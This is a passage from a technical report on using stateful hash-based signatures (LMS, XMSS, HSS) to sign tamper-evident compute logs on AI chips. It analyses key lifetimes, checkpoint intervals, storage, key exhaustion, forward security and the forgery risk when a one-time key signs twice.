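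On these figures, LMS is the better choice for a log with a checkpoint every minute. The tallest single XMSS tree that Cooper and colleagues approve has height 20 and would run out of signatures after two years. The next larger capacity they approve is 2^40 signatures, which requires XMSS^MT and signatures of at least 5,605 bytes. LMS offers a single tree of height 25, which would last 64 years, with signatures about a third as long. With hourly checkpoints, this advantage disappears, because an XMSS tree of height 16 would last seven and a half years and one of height 20 would last 120.

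### One signature for many entries

A detailed log can produce entries much faster than once a second. Petrie and Aarne consider recording every kernel (a small program that carries out one step of a larger job) that a chip runs. They roughly estimate that a chip runs ten kernels a second and that each takes 1 KB to describe. If the chip signed every entry with an LMS key of height 25, it would exhaust the key in 39 days, and the signatures would take up nearly twice as much space as the entries.

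The estimate of ten signatures a second may well be low, since many kernels finish in less than a millisecond. At 1,000 signatures a second, the same key lasts nine hours. McGrew and colleagues use that rate for their lifetime figures, although they doubt that anyone would sustain it.

The chip can avoid this by building a Merkle tree over the entries and signing only its root. At ten entries a second, a one-minute checkpoint covers 600 entries, and the signature adds about 3 bytes per entry instead of 1,932. To prove that an entry is genuine, the holder supplies the entry, ten hashes from the log's tree (320 bytes) and the signed checkpoint. An hourly checkpoint would cover 36,000 entries and require 16 hashes. The number of entries doesn't affect the key's lifetime, so the designer can choose the checkpoint interval and the log's level of detail separately.

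The newest entries still have no protection until the next checkpoint. If the chip fails 50 seconds after its last checkpoint, about 500 entries are left unsigned, and any that were only in the chip's working memory are lost.

A holder could exploit this by cutting the power just before each checkpoint. Petrie and Aarne put the H100's peak speed at about 2 × 10^15 8-bit operations a second, which comes to 1.2 × 10^17 a minute and 7 × 10^18 an hour. To hide 10^25 operations, the EU's threshold for additional duties, a holder with 10,000 such chips would need at least 140 well-timed power cuts per chip if checkpoints were hourly, or one every two or three days for a year. Checkpoints every minute would raise that to about 8,400 per chip, too many to pass as accidental.

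Shorter intervals therefore help, but the chip can also protect the entries between checkpoints. It could keep a running hash of them in memory that survives a power cut and that the holder cannot change, then sign that hash when it restarts. The holder would have to produce entries that match the hash, so cutting the power would no longer erase entries undetected. The unsigned entries would then be at risk only if the chip failed permanently. The chip would have to write to the protected memory frequently, so a designer would have to check that the memory can withstand this for the life of the chip.

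A chip could also sign after a set amount of work as well as after a set time. For example, it might make a checkpoint every hour when idle and after every 10^17 operations when busy. This directly limits how much computation one interruption can hide. At the H100's peak speed, the chip would sign about every 50 seconds, and a key with 2^25 signatures would last more than 50 years at that rate.

### Storing the signatures

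A chip that signs one checkpoint a minute produces about 2.63 million signatures in five years. At 1,932 bytes each, LMS signatures take up 5.1 GB per chip, or about 510 TB for a cluster of 100,000 chips. XMSS^MT with two layers of height 20 would need 14.7 GB per chip for the same checkpoints. Hourly checkpoints with the LMS key would need only 85 MB per chip.

None of these amounts is a serious burden for a data centre. By comparison, five years of kernel descriptions at 10 KB a second would take about 1.6 TB per chip, roughly 300 times as much as the LMS signatures at one a minute. The chip doesn't have to store the signatures, because they are public and the holder cannot alter them without making them invalid. The holder can still delete them, so a verifier would want its own copies or a rule that treats missing checkpoints as a breach.

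An archive can save space because neighbouring signatures repeat much of their content. With HSS at height 15 over height 10, up to 1,024 consecutive checkpoints include the same signature on the lower tree's root. An archive that stores this part once needs about 1,454 bytes per checkpoint instead of 3,124. It could also avoid storing duplicate nodes for a single tree, because neighbouring authentication paths share most of their upper nodes.

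Deleting old signatures would save more. Because checkpoints are cumulative, one recent signature is enough to show that the chip attested to the whole log up to that point. But a verifier who wants to account for every index must keep every signature.

### Why tall trees take so long to generate

As the size table shows, doubling the capacity of a single tree adds only 32 bytes to each signature. The main drawback of a tall tree is key generation, because the chip has to compute every leaf. With W = 256, each leaf requires 34 × 255 = 8,670 chain hashes, plus a few more hashes to combine the results. A tree of height 25 has 33.6 million leaves, so the chip must compute about 291 billion chain hashes before it can publish its public key.

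McGrew and colleagues timed key generation on a server that ran several threads but had no special instructions for SHA-256. Their results work out to roughly 50 million hashes a second. A small security block inside an AI chip would probably be much slower. The last column below assumes one million hashes a second, a round number chosen for illustration.

| Height of LMS tree, W = 256 | Chain hashes | Measured on the server | At one million hashes a second |
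|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8.9 million | Not reported | 9 seconds |
| 15 | 284 million | 6 seconds | 5 minutes |
| 20 | 9.1 billion | 3 minutes | 2.5 hours |
| 25 | 291 billion | 1.5 hours | 3.4 days |

A manufacturer is unlikely to keep every chip on a test bench for 3.4 days. The chip could finish the hashing after delivery, but the verifier would then have to get the public key from a device that the holder might already have tampered with. The AI chip's main processors could do the hashing far faster, but the secret seed would have to leave the protected module, which SP 800-208 forbids.

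A smaller W reduces the work. With W = 16, each leaf takes 1,005 chain hashes, so a tree of height 25 would be ready in a little over nine hours at the assumed speed. But the signature grows from 1,932 to 2,988 bytes.

Multi-trees reduce the initial work much further. With HSS at height 15 over height 10, the top tree takes five minutes to build and the first lower tree another nine seconds. The total capacity is still 2^25 signatures. Each signature is 3,124 bytes, 62% more than with the single tree at W = 256 but only 5% more than with the single tree at W = 16. At one checkpoint a minute, each lower tree lasts 17 hours, so the chip has plenty of time to prepare the next one in the background.

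XMSS^MT makes the same trade-off with more layers. According to Huelsing and colleagues, splitting a total height of 20 into two layers cuts key generation from 1.27 billion hash calls to 2.5 million, and four layers cut it to about 155,000. The signature grows from 2,820 bytes to 4,963 and then 9,251. Adding layers reduces key generation time exponentially and increases signature length linearly. Two layers already reduce key generation to seconds or minutes for most capacities a log would need, so there is little reason to use more.

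For a compute log, HSS at height 15 over height 10 looks like a better default than a single tree. It shortens key generation at the factory but adds about 1,200 bytes to each signature. Storage is cheap, and the archive can remove most of the repeated data. However, the chip has to protect secrets and counters at two levels instead of one.

### Signing and verification speed

On the same server, using one thread and W = 256, McGrew and colleagues took about 4 milliseconds to sign a short message with a two-level key and 2.6 milliseconds to verify the signature. They estimate that W = 16 could make all operations up to eight times as fast.

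*Stateful Hash-Based Signature (SHBS) Benchmark Data for XMSS and LMS* covers many more parameter sets but reports times only for verification. It omits signing and key generation because it is intended for systems in which one central signer serves many devices, as with firmware. Each time is the average of 1,000 verifications on an x86 processor, the type in most PCs and servers.

Tree height hardly affects verification time. For LMS with W = 16, verification took between 0.70 and 0.75 million cycles at every height from 5 to 25. There is no timing for height 25 with W = 256, which gives the smallest signature at that capacity, because the software library failed on it. Shorter trees with W = 256 took 5.6 to 6.8 million cycles, and height 25 is probably close to that. The choice of hash function matters more for XMSS. At height 20, verification with SHAKE256 took 2.90 million cycles, 37%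 fewer than with SHA-256.

The two-level HSS timings are harder to trust. All the keys with W = 256 at both levels need about the same number of hashes to verify a signature, yet their verification times range from 11.5 to 28.2 million cycles, and the tallest key is the fastest. Something other than the signature scheme must have affected those measurements, so they support only rough comparisons.

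Checking every signature in a five-year log with one checkpoint a minute would take about 1.7 hours per chip on a single 3 GHz core, assuming 6.82 million cycles per signature. With W = 16, it would take ten minutes. For 100,000 chips, a 64-core server would need about 108 days, or about 11 days with W = 16. An inspector who wanted to check everything would therefore have a reason to prefer W = 16, even though the signatures are longer.

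Neither set of measurements covers the small, slow processors that might sign a log inside a chip. Arm's standard programming interface for cryptography on such processors can verify both kinds of signature but doesn't support their private keys or signing, according to Arm's pages *Leighton-Micali Signatures* and *eXtended Merkle Signature Scheme*. A chip designer would have to find or write the signing software separately.

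According to Huelsing and colleagues' worst-case figures, signing with XMSS takes as much work as computing about h/2 leaves in a tree with h levels. If the same holds for an LMS tree of height 25 with W = 256, a signature takes roughly 110,000 hashes, or about a tenth of a second at one million hashes a second. That is no problem at one signature a minute, but at one a second, the hashing circuit would be busy about a tenth of the time.

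Caching all the nodes of a tree of height 25 would take about 2.1 GB of ordinary memory. Signing would then need only the roughly 4,300 hashes for the one-time signature, which would take about 4 milliseconds.

### When a key runs out

Once a key has used its last index, the chip must not sign anything more with that key. McGrew and colleagues make this an absolute rule for HSS, and their signing algorithm returns a failure when the top tree has no keys left.

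A key can run out of signatures if the chip stays in service longer than planned or signs more often than expected. A chip that reserves indexes in blocks also loses some unused ones at every restart. The simplest protection is to give the key spare signatures. Wiggers and colleagues estimate that a tree tall enough to absorb such losses makes signatures 2% to 12% longer. At one checkpoint a minute, a key with 2^25 signatures could lose five out of every six and still last ten years.

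Wiggers and colleagues also suggest warning the user when a set number of signatures remain, and requiring an acknowledgement that is hard to skip. The threshold should leave enough time to replace the key. At one checkpoint a minute, 90 days' notice would need a threshold of about 130,000 signatures, which is 12% of a key with 2^20 signatures but only 0.4% of one with 2^25.

In a compute log, the warning that a key is running out of signatures has to reach the verifier, because a key holder who wants the log to end would acknowledge it and do nothing. The verifier can generate the warning itself from the index in each signature. If a key that can make 1,048,576 signatures has reached index 920,000 and its index advances by 1,440 a day, it has about 89 days left.

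#### Forcing a key to run out

A holder who can make the chip sign on request can deliberately use up its key. At 4 milliseconds per signature, a key with 2^20 signatures would last 70 minutes, and one with 2^25 would last 37 hours. Even at a tenth of a second per signature, the larger key would run out in 39 days. The holder could then claim that the key had run out through normal use.

The chip should therefore control when it signs. A timer or an operation counter inside the protected module can trigger checkpoints, with no command that lets outside software request more. Some designs, such as the signed count that Baker and colleagues propose, also need the chip to answer a verifier's questions. The chip could do this without using an extra signature by including the verifier's random number in its next scheduled checkpoint, though the verifier would wait up to a minute.

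Restarts also need care, because if the chip signs a checkpoint whenever it starts, a holder can use up signatures by switching it off and on. One restart every two minutes would use 720 signatures a day. That is less than a log with a checkpoint every minute normally uses in a day, but it would exhaust an hourly log's key of height 15, which the designer expected to last 3.7 years, in about 45 days.

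A minimum interval between signatures limits every attack of this kind. If the chip never signs more than once in ten seconds, a key with 2^25 signatures will last at least 10.6 years, whatever the holder does to the software. The chip has to enforce the limit after a restart too, and it needs a clock that the holder cannot speed up. If the holder ran the clock at twice normal speed, the guaranteed life would fall to 5.3 years. Wiggers and colleagues describe a related danger in systems that choose indexes by the time of day, where someone who moves the clock forward makes the signer skip indexes it could have used.

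#### Stopping, slowing down or changing keys

A designer still has to decide what the chip does if its key has few signatures left. The worst choice would be to let the chip keep working without a log, because its holder could then escape logging by using up the key.

If the chip instead stops working when its key runs out of signatures, the holder has a strong reason to protect the key, since running out would mean losing an expensive processor. But this rule creates a new danger for honest holders, because a software fault, or an intruder who found a way to trigger signatures, could disable a whole cluster. The rule also requires hardware that can block the chip's main processors, which is a larger change than adding a log.

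A chip that is running out of signatures can keep its log going by signing less often. With 100,000 signatures left, it can make a checkpoint every minute for 69 days or every hour for more than 11 years. It could also slow down gradually. At one checkpoint a minute, half of a key's 2^20 signatures last about a year. If the chip then doubles the interval, half of the remaining signatures last another year, and so on, until checkpoints are 32 minutes apart in the sixth year. The chip would still hash every entry, but more entries would be waiting for a signature at any moment, and a power cut could hide them. A holder might therefore use up most of the key on purpose, so that the chip switches from minute to hourly checkpoints and each later power cut could hide 60 times as much work.

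Moving to a new key avoids both problems. The chip generates a second key while the first still has signatures left, and the old key signs the new public key so that the verifier can follow the change. This uses one signature and keeps the interval the same. Generating a new LMS tree of height 20 would take 2.5 hours at one million hashes a second, so the chip must start early enough, and it must reserve one of the old key's signatures for the handover. The verifier must also keep track of more public keys.

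For a log with a checkpoint every minute, the most sensible choice is a key with 2^25 signatures and a minimum signing interval, so that the key outlasts the chip under normal use. If the key runs out anyway, the chip can switch to a new one, and it should stop only if it cannot produce one. The chip should also reserve a few signatures for a closing statement that says why the log ended and how many entries it has. Otherwise, a verifier who stops receiving checkpoints cannot tell whether the key has run out, the chip has failed or the holder is withholding the rest of the log.

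## When old records stay safe after a key is stolen

Anyone who copies a chip's signing key can cast doubt on every checkpoint the chip has ever signed. Suppose the chip's holder opens it after four years and reads out its seed. The holder can then recreate the one-time key for any checkpoint from the first year and use it to sign a different checkpoint. Each checkpoint includes the one before it, so the holder must also re-sign every later one. At one checkpoint a minute, that takes at most 2.1 million signatures, or less than two and a half hours at 4 milliseconds each.

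Instead of forging entries, the holder could publish its own chip's key and argue that anyone might have written the incriminating ones.

A signature scheme has forward security if someone who steals today's private key cannot forge signatures for earlier periods. With such a scheme, records signed before the theft would remain trustworthy, and the key holder could plausibly blame a forger only for later ones.

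### Periods, key updates and a break-in

*Two remarks on public key cryptology* (Anderson, 2002) describes an idea that dates from talks in 1997. The signer divides the life of a key pair into periods. The public key stays the same, but at the end of each period the signer computes a new private key from the current one and destroys the old one. In Anderson's own sketch, the signer started with a list of secrets and erased one or more after each signature.

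Bellare and Miner (1999), in *A forward-secure digital signature scheme*, turned the idea into a formal definition and proved that a scheme of their own met it. Their scheme depends on the difficulty of factoring large numbers, so a quantum computer running Shor's algorithm would break it. The definition applies to any signature scheme whose private key changes over time. It takes the form of a game between a signer and an attacker:

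1. The signer generates a public key and a first private key, sk_0, and gives the attacker the public key.
2. In each period i, the attacker may choose messages and receive signatures on them made with sk_i. The signer then computes sk_(i+1) from sk_i and erases sk_i.
3. In a period b of its choice, the attacker breaks in and receives sk_b.
4. The attacker wins if it produces a valid signature for an earlier period j < b on a message that the signer did not sign in that period.

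The scheme is forward-secure if no attacker with realistic computing power has more than a negligible chance of winning. Forgeries for period b and later don't count, because anyone with sk_b can make them.

A period can be a day or any other unit. *XMSS – A Practical Forward Secure Signature Scheme Based on Minimal Security Assumptions* (Buchmann, Dahmen and Hülsing, 2011) treats each signature as its own period, so a tree of height 20 has about a million periods. The verifier can then read a signature's period from its index. A thief can still write an old date into a new checkpoint, but the index will be too high for that date.

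The term "forward security" causes some confusion because the property protects records signed before the key was stolen. Anderson notes that some people call this "backward security" and use "forward security" for schemes that protect future messages after a theft. Signature researchers have mostly kept the original term.

Forward security also limits how much of the log is lost when a key is revoked. A verifier who learns of a theft can reject signatures from a certain index onwards and still trust the earlier ones. Without forward security, the verifier would have to distrust the whole log. SP 800-208 leaves out revocation procedures but describes them as arguably even more important for stateful schemes than for others, and warns that timely and robust revocation is often difficult in practice.

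### Why a moving counter is not enough

LMS and XMSS seem to be forward-secure, since each signature uses a new one-time key and the signer never needs the old one again. Hülsing (2013), in *XMSS Practical Hash-Based Signatures*, lists "inherently forward secure" among the advantages of hash-based signatures. Yavuz and Behnia (2022), in *FROG*, name audit logs as a use for forward-secure signatures and call XMSS and LMS the most efficient quantum-resistant examples. They also note that forward-secure signatures are stateful by design. The private key does have to change, but a stateful scheme is not necessarily forward-secure.

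Old records stay safe after a theft if the signer chooses every one-time key at random, stores the keys separately and erases each one after use. A thief would then find only unused keys. The old signatures reveal some values from their hash chains, but the checksum prevents anyone from using those values to sign a different message.

Few signers work this way, because the keys take up too much space. With W = 256 and 256-bit hashes, a one-time key consists of 34 secret values, or 1,088 bytes. A tree of height 25 would need 36.5 GB of secret storage. This is why signers usually derive the keys from one short seed instead. The LMS specification computes the secret start of chain i in one-time key q as

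x_(q,i) = H(I ‖ q ‖ i ‖ 255 ‖ seed),

where I is the key's public identifier and 255 is a fixed label. Everything in this formula except the seed is public.

Suppose a chip has a small tree with indexes 0 to 7 and has used the first five. Its counter stands at 5, so it will not sign with index 2 again. But a thief who has the seed can put q = 2 into the formula, obtain all the secret values for that key, and sign any message with them. In the terms of the game, the signer moved its counter but never replaced the secret. Wiggers and colleagues make the same distinction when they define the private key as a static secret, separate from the state.

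SP 800-208 requires this kind of derivation. An LMS tree must generate every secret value from the same seed, using the method in the LMS specification, and an XMSS tree must derive all its one-time keys from one private seed. A chip that follows the standard in the usual way keeps the seed for as long as the tree is in use, so it does not have forward security within that tree.

The standard specifies how to generate the keys but does not require the chip to keep the seed afterwards. A chip could derive all its one-time keys at the start, store them, erase the seed, and then erase each key as it is used. This seems to conform to the standard as written, although a testing laboratory might disagree. But storing all the keys would again require 36.5 GB, so this approach is practical only for much smaller trees.

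### Replacing each seed with its successor

Buchmann and colleagues published XMSS in two versions. The basic one derives all the one-time keys from a single seed, much as SP 800-208 now requires. The other achieves forward security by changing only how the signer generates its keys. It uses a forward-secure generator, which turns one secret state into a new state and a seed for one signature. Writing s_i for the state before signature i and f for a function whose outputs look random to anyone who doesn't know its key,

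s_(i+1) = f(s_i, 0) and r_i = f(s_i, 1),

where s_i is the key of the function. The signer uses r_i to derive all the secret values in one-time key i. After signing, it erases r_i and replaces s_i with s_(i+1).

A thief who breaks into the eight-key chip after five signatures finds s_5 and can compute r_5, then s_6 and r_6, and so on to the end of the tree. Forging a signature with index 4 would require r_4, which comes from s_4, and the thief would have to run f backwards to get s_4 from s_5.

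Buchmann and colleagues proved that this version is forward-secure if nobody can find second preimages for the hash function or distinguish the outputs of f from random ones. Part of the proof relies on guessing the moment of the break-in, and the guess is seldom right because there are 2^h possible moments. Together with a similar loss in the proof for the generator, this multiplies the attacker's chance of breaking f by 2^(2h+1) in the final bound. At height 25, the factor is 2^51, which leaves an adequate security margin with a 256-bit function but a thin one with a 128-bit function. The factor limits what the proof can guarantee, but no known attack exploits it.

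The generator also has a practical drawback. To prepare authentication paths, a signer usually computes some leaves long before it uses their keys. With a fixed seed it can compute any leaf directly, but with the generator it has to step through all the states in between. Buchmann and colleagues avoid this by storing 2h states from different points ahead of the current index, which takes 1,280 bytes for a tree of height 20 with 256-bit states. Because these states are all ahead of the current index, stealing them doesn't expose past keys. A chip that caches the whole tree of public nodes in ordinary memory could store only the current state.

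The public key and signatures have the same format and length in both versions. Verification is also the same, because it doesn't depend on how the signer produced the starts of the hash chains. For the same reason, the generator should work with LMS and the current version of XMSS, although the 2011 proof covers only the original design.

This compatibility also means that a verifier cannot tell from the signatures whether a chip erases its old secrets, so it has to rely on the manufacturer or on someone who has examined the design. Official validation would not help, because a chip with this generator does not derive its keys as SP 800-208 prescribes. A designer who wants both forward security and a certificate under the standard needs another approach.

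### Results from a smart card

Hülsing, Busold and Buchmann (2013), in *Forward Secure Signatures on Smart Cards*, tested the generator on an Infineon SLE78, a smart card with a 16-bit processor running at 33 MHz, 8 KB of working memory and 404 KB of permanent memory. They chose a card because forward security depends on the signer actually deleting its old keys, and because the card could generate its own key pair and never release the private key.

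Key generation was the main obstacle. A single XMSS tree with 65,536 signatures took 15 to 20 minutes to generate, depending on W. XMSS+ shortens this by using two levels of trees, each half the height and with its own forward-secure generator. The card builds the next lower tree gradually as it signs with the current one. The table compares the W = 16 versions with two conventional schemes on the same card. The XMSS signing times are worst cases.

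| Scheme | Key generation | Signing | Verification |
|---|---|---|---|
| XMSS+, 2^20 signatures | 28.3 s | 124 ms | 22 ms |
| XMSS+, 2^16 signatures | 6.7 s | 118 ms | 22 ms |
| XMSS, 2^16 signatures | 20 minutes | 159 ms | 18 ms |
| RSA, 2048 bits | 11 s on average | 190 ms | 7 ms |
| ECDSA, 256 bits | 95 ms | 100 ms | 58 ms |

On this card, forward-secure signing was about as fast as signing with the conventional schemes. The larger XMSS+ key needed 3,744 bytes of storage, and its signatures were 1,956 bytes long.

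These figures don't apply directly to LMS or XMSS under SP 800-208. The card built its hash function from AES-128, a block cipher that it had special circuits for, and each hash was only 128 bits long. For the larger key in the table, the proof guarantees 67 bits of security, although the best known attacks would take about 2^128 steps. Signatures with 256-bit hashes would be about two and a half times as long.

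The key-generation times still give a useful idea of speed. They work out to roughly 70,000 cipher calls a second, far below the one million hashes a second assumed earlier for a security block in an AI chip. If the card could compute standard hashes at that rate, it would generate an LMS tree with 1,024 one-time keys and W = 256 in about two minutes. A tree of that size lasts 17 hours at one checkpoint a minute, so even hardware this slow could prepare the next tree in time.

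Wear on the permanent memory may be a bigger problem, because the card has to save a new state after every signature. Each memory page withstands about 500,000 writes, and the card spreads its writes over the 33 pages of a memory sector, for a total of about 16.5 million. Hülsing and colleagues kept the number of writes below five million for a key with 2^20 signatures, or just under five per signature. At the same rate, ten years of per-minute checkpoints would take up to 25 million writes, which would require two sectors.

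Spreading writes across pages creates a risk for forward security. If the card saves each new state on a different page, the previous state may remain on its old page until the card reuses that page. A thief who read the whole memory could then recover the keys for several past signatures, perhaps many. A designer who copies this method has to make sure that the chip wipes the old page immediately and leaves no older copy of its memory elsewhere, since restoring one would bring back the erased keys.

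### The upper tree as a weak point

Multi-tree keys seem to make forward security easier to achieve within the standard. SP 800-208 requires a separate random seed for each tree, so a chip can generate a new lower tree, use all its one-time keys, and erase its seed before moving to the next tree. The HSS key recommended earlier has an upper tree of height 15 and lower trees of height 10. At one checkpoint a minute, each lower tree lasts 1,024 minutes. Once its seed is then erased, nobody can recreate its keys.

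The upper tree defeats this plan if its seed stays on the chip. Number the lower trees from 0, so that tree 300 begins its work on day 214. Four years later, the holder breaks in and finds the upper seed. The seed of tree 300 is long gone, but the holder doesn't need it. It can

- recreate the upper one-time key with index 300, which signed the root of the original tree;
- generate a substitute lower tree from a seed of its own;
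- sign the substitute's root with upper key 300;
- sign 1,024 new checkpoints with the substitute.

Each of these signatures passes verification because its upper part still leads to the genuine top root. The holder then does the same for tree 301 and every later tree, so that each new checkpoint contains the one before it. Upper key 300 has now signed two different roots, but only someone who has kept one of the original signatures can detect this.

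A multi-tree key is therefore forward-secure only if both levels are. Hülsing and colleagues gave the smart card's upper tree a forward-secure generator too, so that the card lost each upper key soon after using it. Their security argument combines the XMSS proof with an earlier proof that joining two forward-secure schemes in this way produces a forward-secure scheme. But a chip that must conform to SP 800-208 cannot use their generator.

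Storing the upper one-time keys separately is more realistic than it was for a single tall tree. Ten years of per-minute checkpoints need about 5,140 lower trees, each signed by its own upper key. At 1,088 bytes each, the upper keys take up 5.6 MB. The chip could derive them at the start, erase the upper seed, and then erase each key after it signs one root. That is a lot of protected memory for a small security block to hold and reliably erase one key at a time, but it may be possible.

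### Keeping the upper tree off the chip

A simpler repair is to keep the upper tree on another device. Cooper and colleagues describe this arrangement for a different purpose, to let several hardware modules share one public key without copying private keys between them. In their design, one module holds the upper tree and signs the roots of lower trees that the other modules generate. They note that the upper key is no longer needed once it has signed every root, because anyone can store the signatures.

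For a compute log, the AI chip would generate only the lower trees, and an outside device, perhaps at the manufacturer, would sign their public keys. The chip would attach the stored signature on the current tree's public key to each checkpoint, and erase each tree's seed after using its last key. SP 800-208 doesn't require this erasure, so the designer has to add it. Both devices can use ordinary LMS, and the verifier receives an ordinary HSS signature.

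A holder who breaks into the chip then finds no upper secret, and can recreate the used one-time keys of the current lower tree but not those of any finished tree. If each lower tree signs 1,024 checkpoints, one a minute, the theft exposes at most about 17 hours of past records, and about half that on average. The last checkpoint from the previous tree also commits to everything before it, so a rewritten history must match the genuine one up to that point.

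The designer can shorten the exposed period by making the lower trees smaller:

| Height of lower tree | Past exposed at one checkpoint a minute | Past exposed at one an hour | Lower trees for ten years at one a minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 32 minutes | 32 hours | 164,000 |
| 10 | 17 hours | 43 days | 5,140 |
| 15 | 23 days | 3.7 years | 161 |

An upper tree of height 20 over lower trees of height 5 gives signatures as long as height 15 over height 10, because the total height is the same, but the number of signatures on roots rises from thousands to more than a hundred thousand. For a log with hourly checkpoints, the smallest lower trees are still clearly the best choice, because a lower tree of height 10 would expose 43 days of records, which could hide a serious training run.

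#### When to sign the lower trees

The outside device can sign all the lower trees at the factory or sign them in batches during the chip's life. Cooper and colleagues advise generating all of them at the start, because no new tree can be added if the module holding the upper key fails. This would also be safest for a log, because the holder would not yet have had access to the chip. The chip would have to store about 164 KB of seeds to cover ten years of per-minute checkpoints. Generating the 5,140 trees with W = 256 would take nearly 13 hours at one million hashes a second. That is much less than the 3.4 days for a single tree of height 25, mainly because the chip generates only as many keys as it expects to use, but it is still long for a production line.

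The factory can destroy the upper key after it has signed the last root. This protects the honest holder as well as the verifier, because a regulator that kept the key could sign a substitute lower tree and fabricate old records for any chip in its registry.

With monthly batches, the chip would need about 43 new trees at a time, which it could generate in six or seven minutes. But the outside device would have to stay in service and check that each root came from the chip. A holder who had broken in could submit its own trees and forge future records. It still could not replace old records, because the device uses each upper key only once. If the holder asked for a substitute for tree 300 in year four, the device would sign it with an upper index of around 2,050, and the verifier would see that the substitute could not date from day 214.

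Batches also make the log depend on a connection. If the device is out of reach for longer than the chip's supply of signed trees lasts, the chip can no longer sign checkpoints. A thief who obtained the upper seed could also rewrite the past in the way described above. But that seed is kept on a machine that somebody else can guard, rather than on a chip in the holder's building, which is closer to the firmware-signing arrangement that SP 800-208 was written for. On balance, signing everything at the factory looks better where production allows the time, and a five-year supply is enough where it doesn't.

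### When nobody reports the theft

Forward security protects everything signed before a break-in, but it doesn't let the verifier determine when the break-in happened. *Strong Forward Security* identifies the time between a theft and its discovery as a vulnerability in all earlier forward-secure schemes. With a smart card, that time may be short. In an example from Hülsing and colleagues, a user loses a card and revokes its key, so an attacker who later extracts the current secret gains nothing. But a holder that breaks into its own AI chip will not report the break-in, and from then on can sign false checkpoints that look valid.

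The verifier therefore needs other evidence of when the chip was intact. Suppose inspectors examine the chip after three years, find no sign of tampering, and write down the current index. If the holder breaks in a year later, the records from before the inspection remain reliable, except for up to 17 hours of records just before it. If the chip used a single lasting seed instead, the holder could rewrite all three years of records.

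However, the inspectors could get much the same protection by taking a copy of the latest checkpoint's hash with them. Even if the holder had the seed, any rewritten records from those three years would not match that hash. This weakens the claim by Buchmann and colleagues that forward security removes the need for timestamps and an online trusted third party. If the verifier receives a checkpoint every day, a stolen seed endangers only about a day of past records, so forward security adds little.

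Forward security is more useful when outside copies are rare, for example if logs stay on the device until an incident or inspectors visit once a year. It also matters if the parties don't trust each other's copies. A holder might claim that a regulator invented the checkpoint in the regulator's files, and a court could not settle this by checking the signature if a stolen key might have produced it. With forward security, the signature shows that the checkpoint came from the chip's own key, as long as the court accepts that the break-in happened later.

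Forward security has no effect on whether the records were true when the chip signed them, so erasing the old keys preserves false entries just as it preserves accurate ones.

It also can't stop the holder from deleting the latest records. Suppose the chip has used indexes up to 500,000 when the holder breaks in, and the last 10,000 checkpoints, about a week's work, contain evidence of a forbidden training run. The holder can't replace the older ones among them, because the chip has erased their keys. But the holder can delete all 10,000 and use the stolen key to sign a new checkpoint with index 500,001 that names number 490,000 as its predecessor. Every remaining signature is valid, so the gap in the indexes is the verifier's only reason to suspect that records from that week are missing.

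## What an attacker gains from two signatures with one key

If a chip signs two different checkpoints with the same one-time key, perhaps after a crash or because someone copied the key, anyone who has both signatures may be able to forge a valid signature on a third checkpoint without having the key. Wiggers and colleagues call such forgeries computationally feasible. The work required varies enormously between pairs of signatures. The damage to a log depends on which tree the key belongs to and what the chip signed afterwards.

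### A second signature in the toy example

The toy key described earlier has W = 4 and four chains, A to D. Its signature on the digest (0,3) released a_0, b_3, c_0 and d_3, which did not allow the attacker to sign any other digest. Suppose the chip now signs (3,0) with the same key. The checksum is again 3, or (0,3) in base 4, so the second signature is

a_3, b_0, c_0, d_3.

The attacker now has the secret starts of chains A, B and C and can compute every value on them. On chain D it has only d_3, so it can sign only digests whose checksum ends in 3. These are (0,3), (1,2), (2,1) and (3,0). The chip has already signed the first and last, but the attacker can now forge signatures on (1,2) and (2,1). To sign (1,2), it hashes a_0 once and b_0 twice, and copies c_0 and d_3.

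A different second digest could have done no harm at all, or could have destroyed the key:

| Second digest | Second signature | New digests the attacker can sign |
|---|---|---|
| (1,3) | a_1, b_3, c_0, d_2 | None |
| (3,0) | a_3, b_0, c_0, d_3 | 2 |
| (2,0) | a_2, b_0, c_1, d_0 | All 14 that remain |

In the last row, the two signatures together reveal the starts of all four chains.

The same rule applies to keys of any size. Write x_j and y_j for the digits of the two signed digests, including the checksum digits, and z_j for the digits of a new digest. The attacker can sign the new digest if

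z_j ≥ min(x_j, y_j) for every j.

Fluhrer states this rule correctly in the main text of his paper but reverses the inequality in an appendix. The counting procedure in that appendix uses the correct direction, so the mistake doesn't affect his results.

### Forging a full-size checkpoint

With a real key, the digest is the output of a hash function, so the attacker cannot choose it directly. Instead, the attacker writes a false checkpoint, assigns it the reused index, and tries different randomizers until the digest satisfies the rule. For each chain, it then takes the earlier of the two released values and hashes forward to the position the new digest requires. It completes the forgery with the authentication path from either genuine signature, which still works because the index is the same.

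This works for XMSS as well as LMS. An honest XMSS chip derives its randomizer from a secret key, but the verifier doesn't have that key, so it has to accept any randomizer. The attacker does the search on its own computers, without using the chip again, and can repeat it for as many false checkpoints as it likes.

Cryptographers measure this work in bits of security, where k bits means about 2^k attempts. Fluhrer set out to correct estimates that Leon Groot Bruinderink and Andreas Hülsing had published in 2017. They had found the exact calculation for Winternitz signatures too complex because the checksum depends on the message digits, so they treated the checksum digits as random and independent. In base 16, a random digit has about a 0.697 chance of being at least as large as the smaller of two other random digits. A key with W = 16 and 256-bit hashes has 67 chains, and 0.697^67 is about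 2^−34.85, so they estimated 34.85 bits of security. For W = 256, with only 34 chains, they estimated 19.75 bits.

Fluhrer tests the simplification, which treats the checksum digits as independent, on a case with a known answer: forgery from a single signature. For W = 16, his formula gives about 2^61 attempts. The attacker would actually need about 2^256, because the checksum rules out every digest except the one already signed, and the attacker would have to find another message with that digest.

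#### Counting the digests exactly

Fluhrer avoids the simplification by counting. The checksum depends only on the sum of the message digits, so it is enough to know how many digests satisfy the rule on their message digits and have each possible sum. The procedure adds one digit at a time. If α_(i,s) is the number of ways to choose the first i digits so that they obey the rule and add up to s, then

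α_(i,s) = Σ α_(i−1,s−k), with k running from min(x_i, y_i) to W − 1.

The calculation starts from α_(0,0) = 1. At the end, it adds up the counts for the sums whose checksum also obeys the rule. If the total is N and the digest has n bits, the attacker needs about 2^n / N attempts.

In the toy example with (0,3) and (3,0), both message digits can take any value. The numbers of digests with sums from 0 to 6 are 1, 2, 3, 4, 3, 2 and 1. Only a sum of 3 gives an acceptable checksum, so N = 4, and an attacker can use a random digest with probability 1/4.

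Fluhrer ran this calculation on many random pairs and got a distribution of security levels for each parameter set. With W = 16 and 256-bit hashes, only 1.4% of pairs keep at least 80 bits of security. With W = 256, the attacker needs at most 2^40 attempts for about a fifth of pairs.

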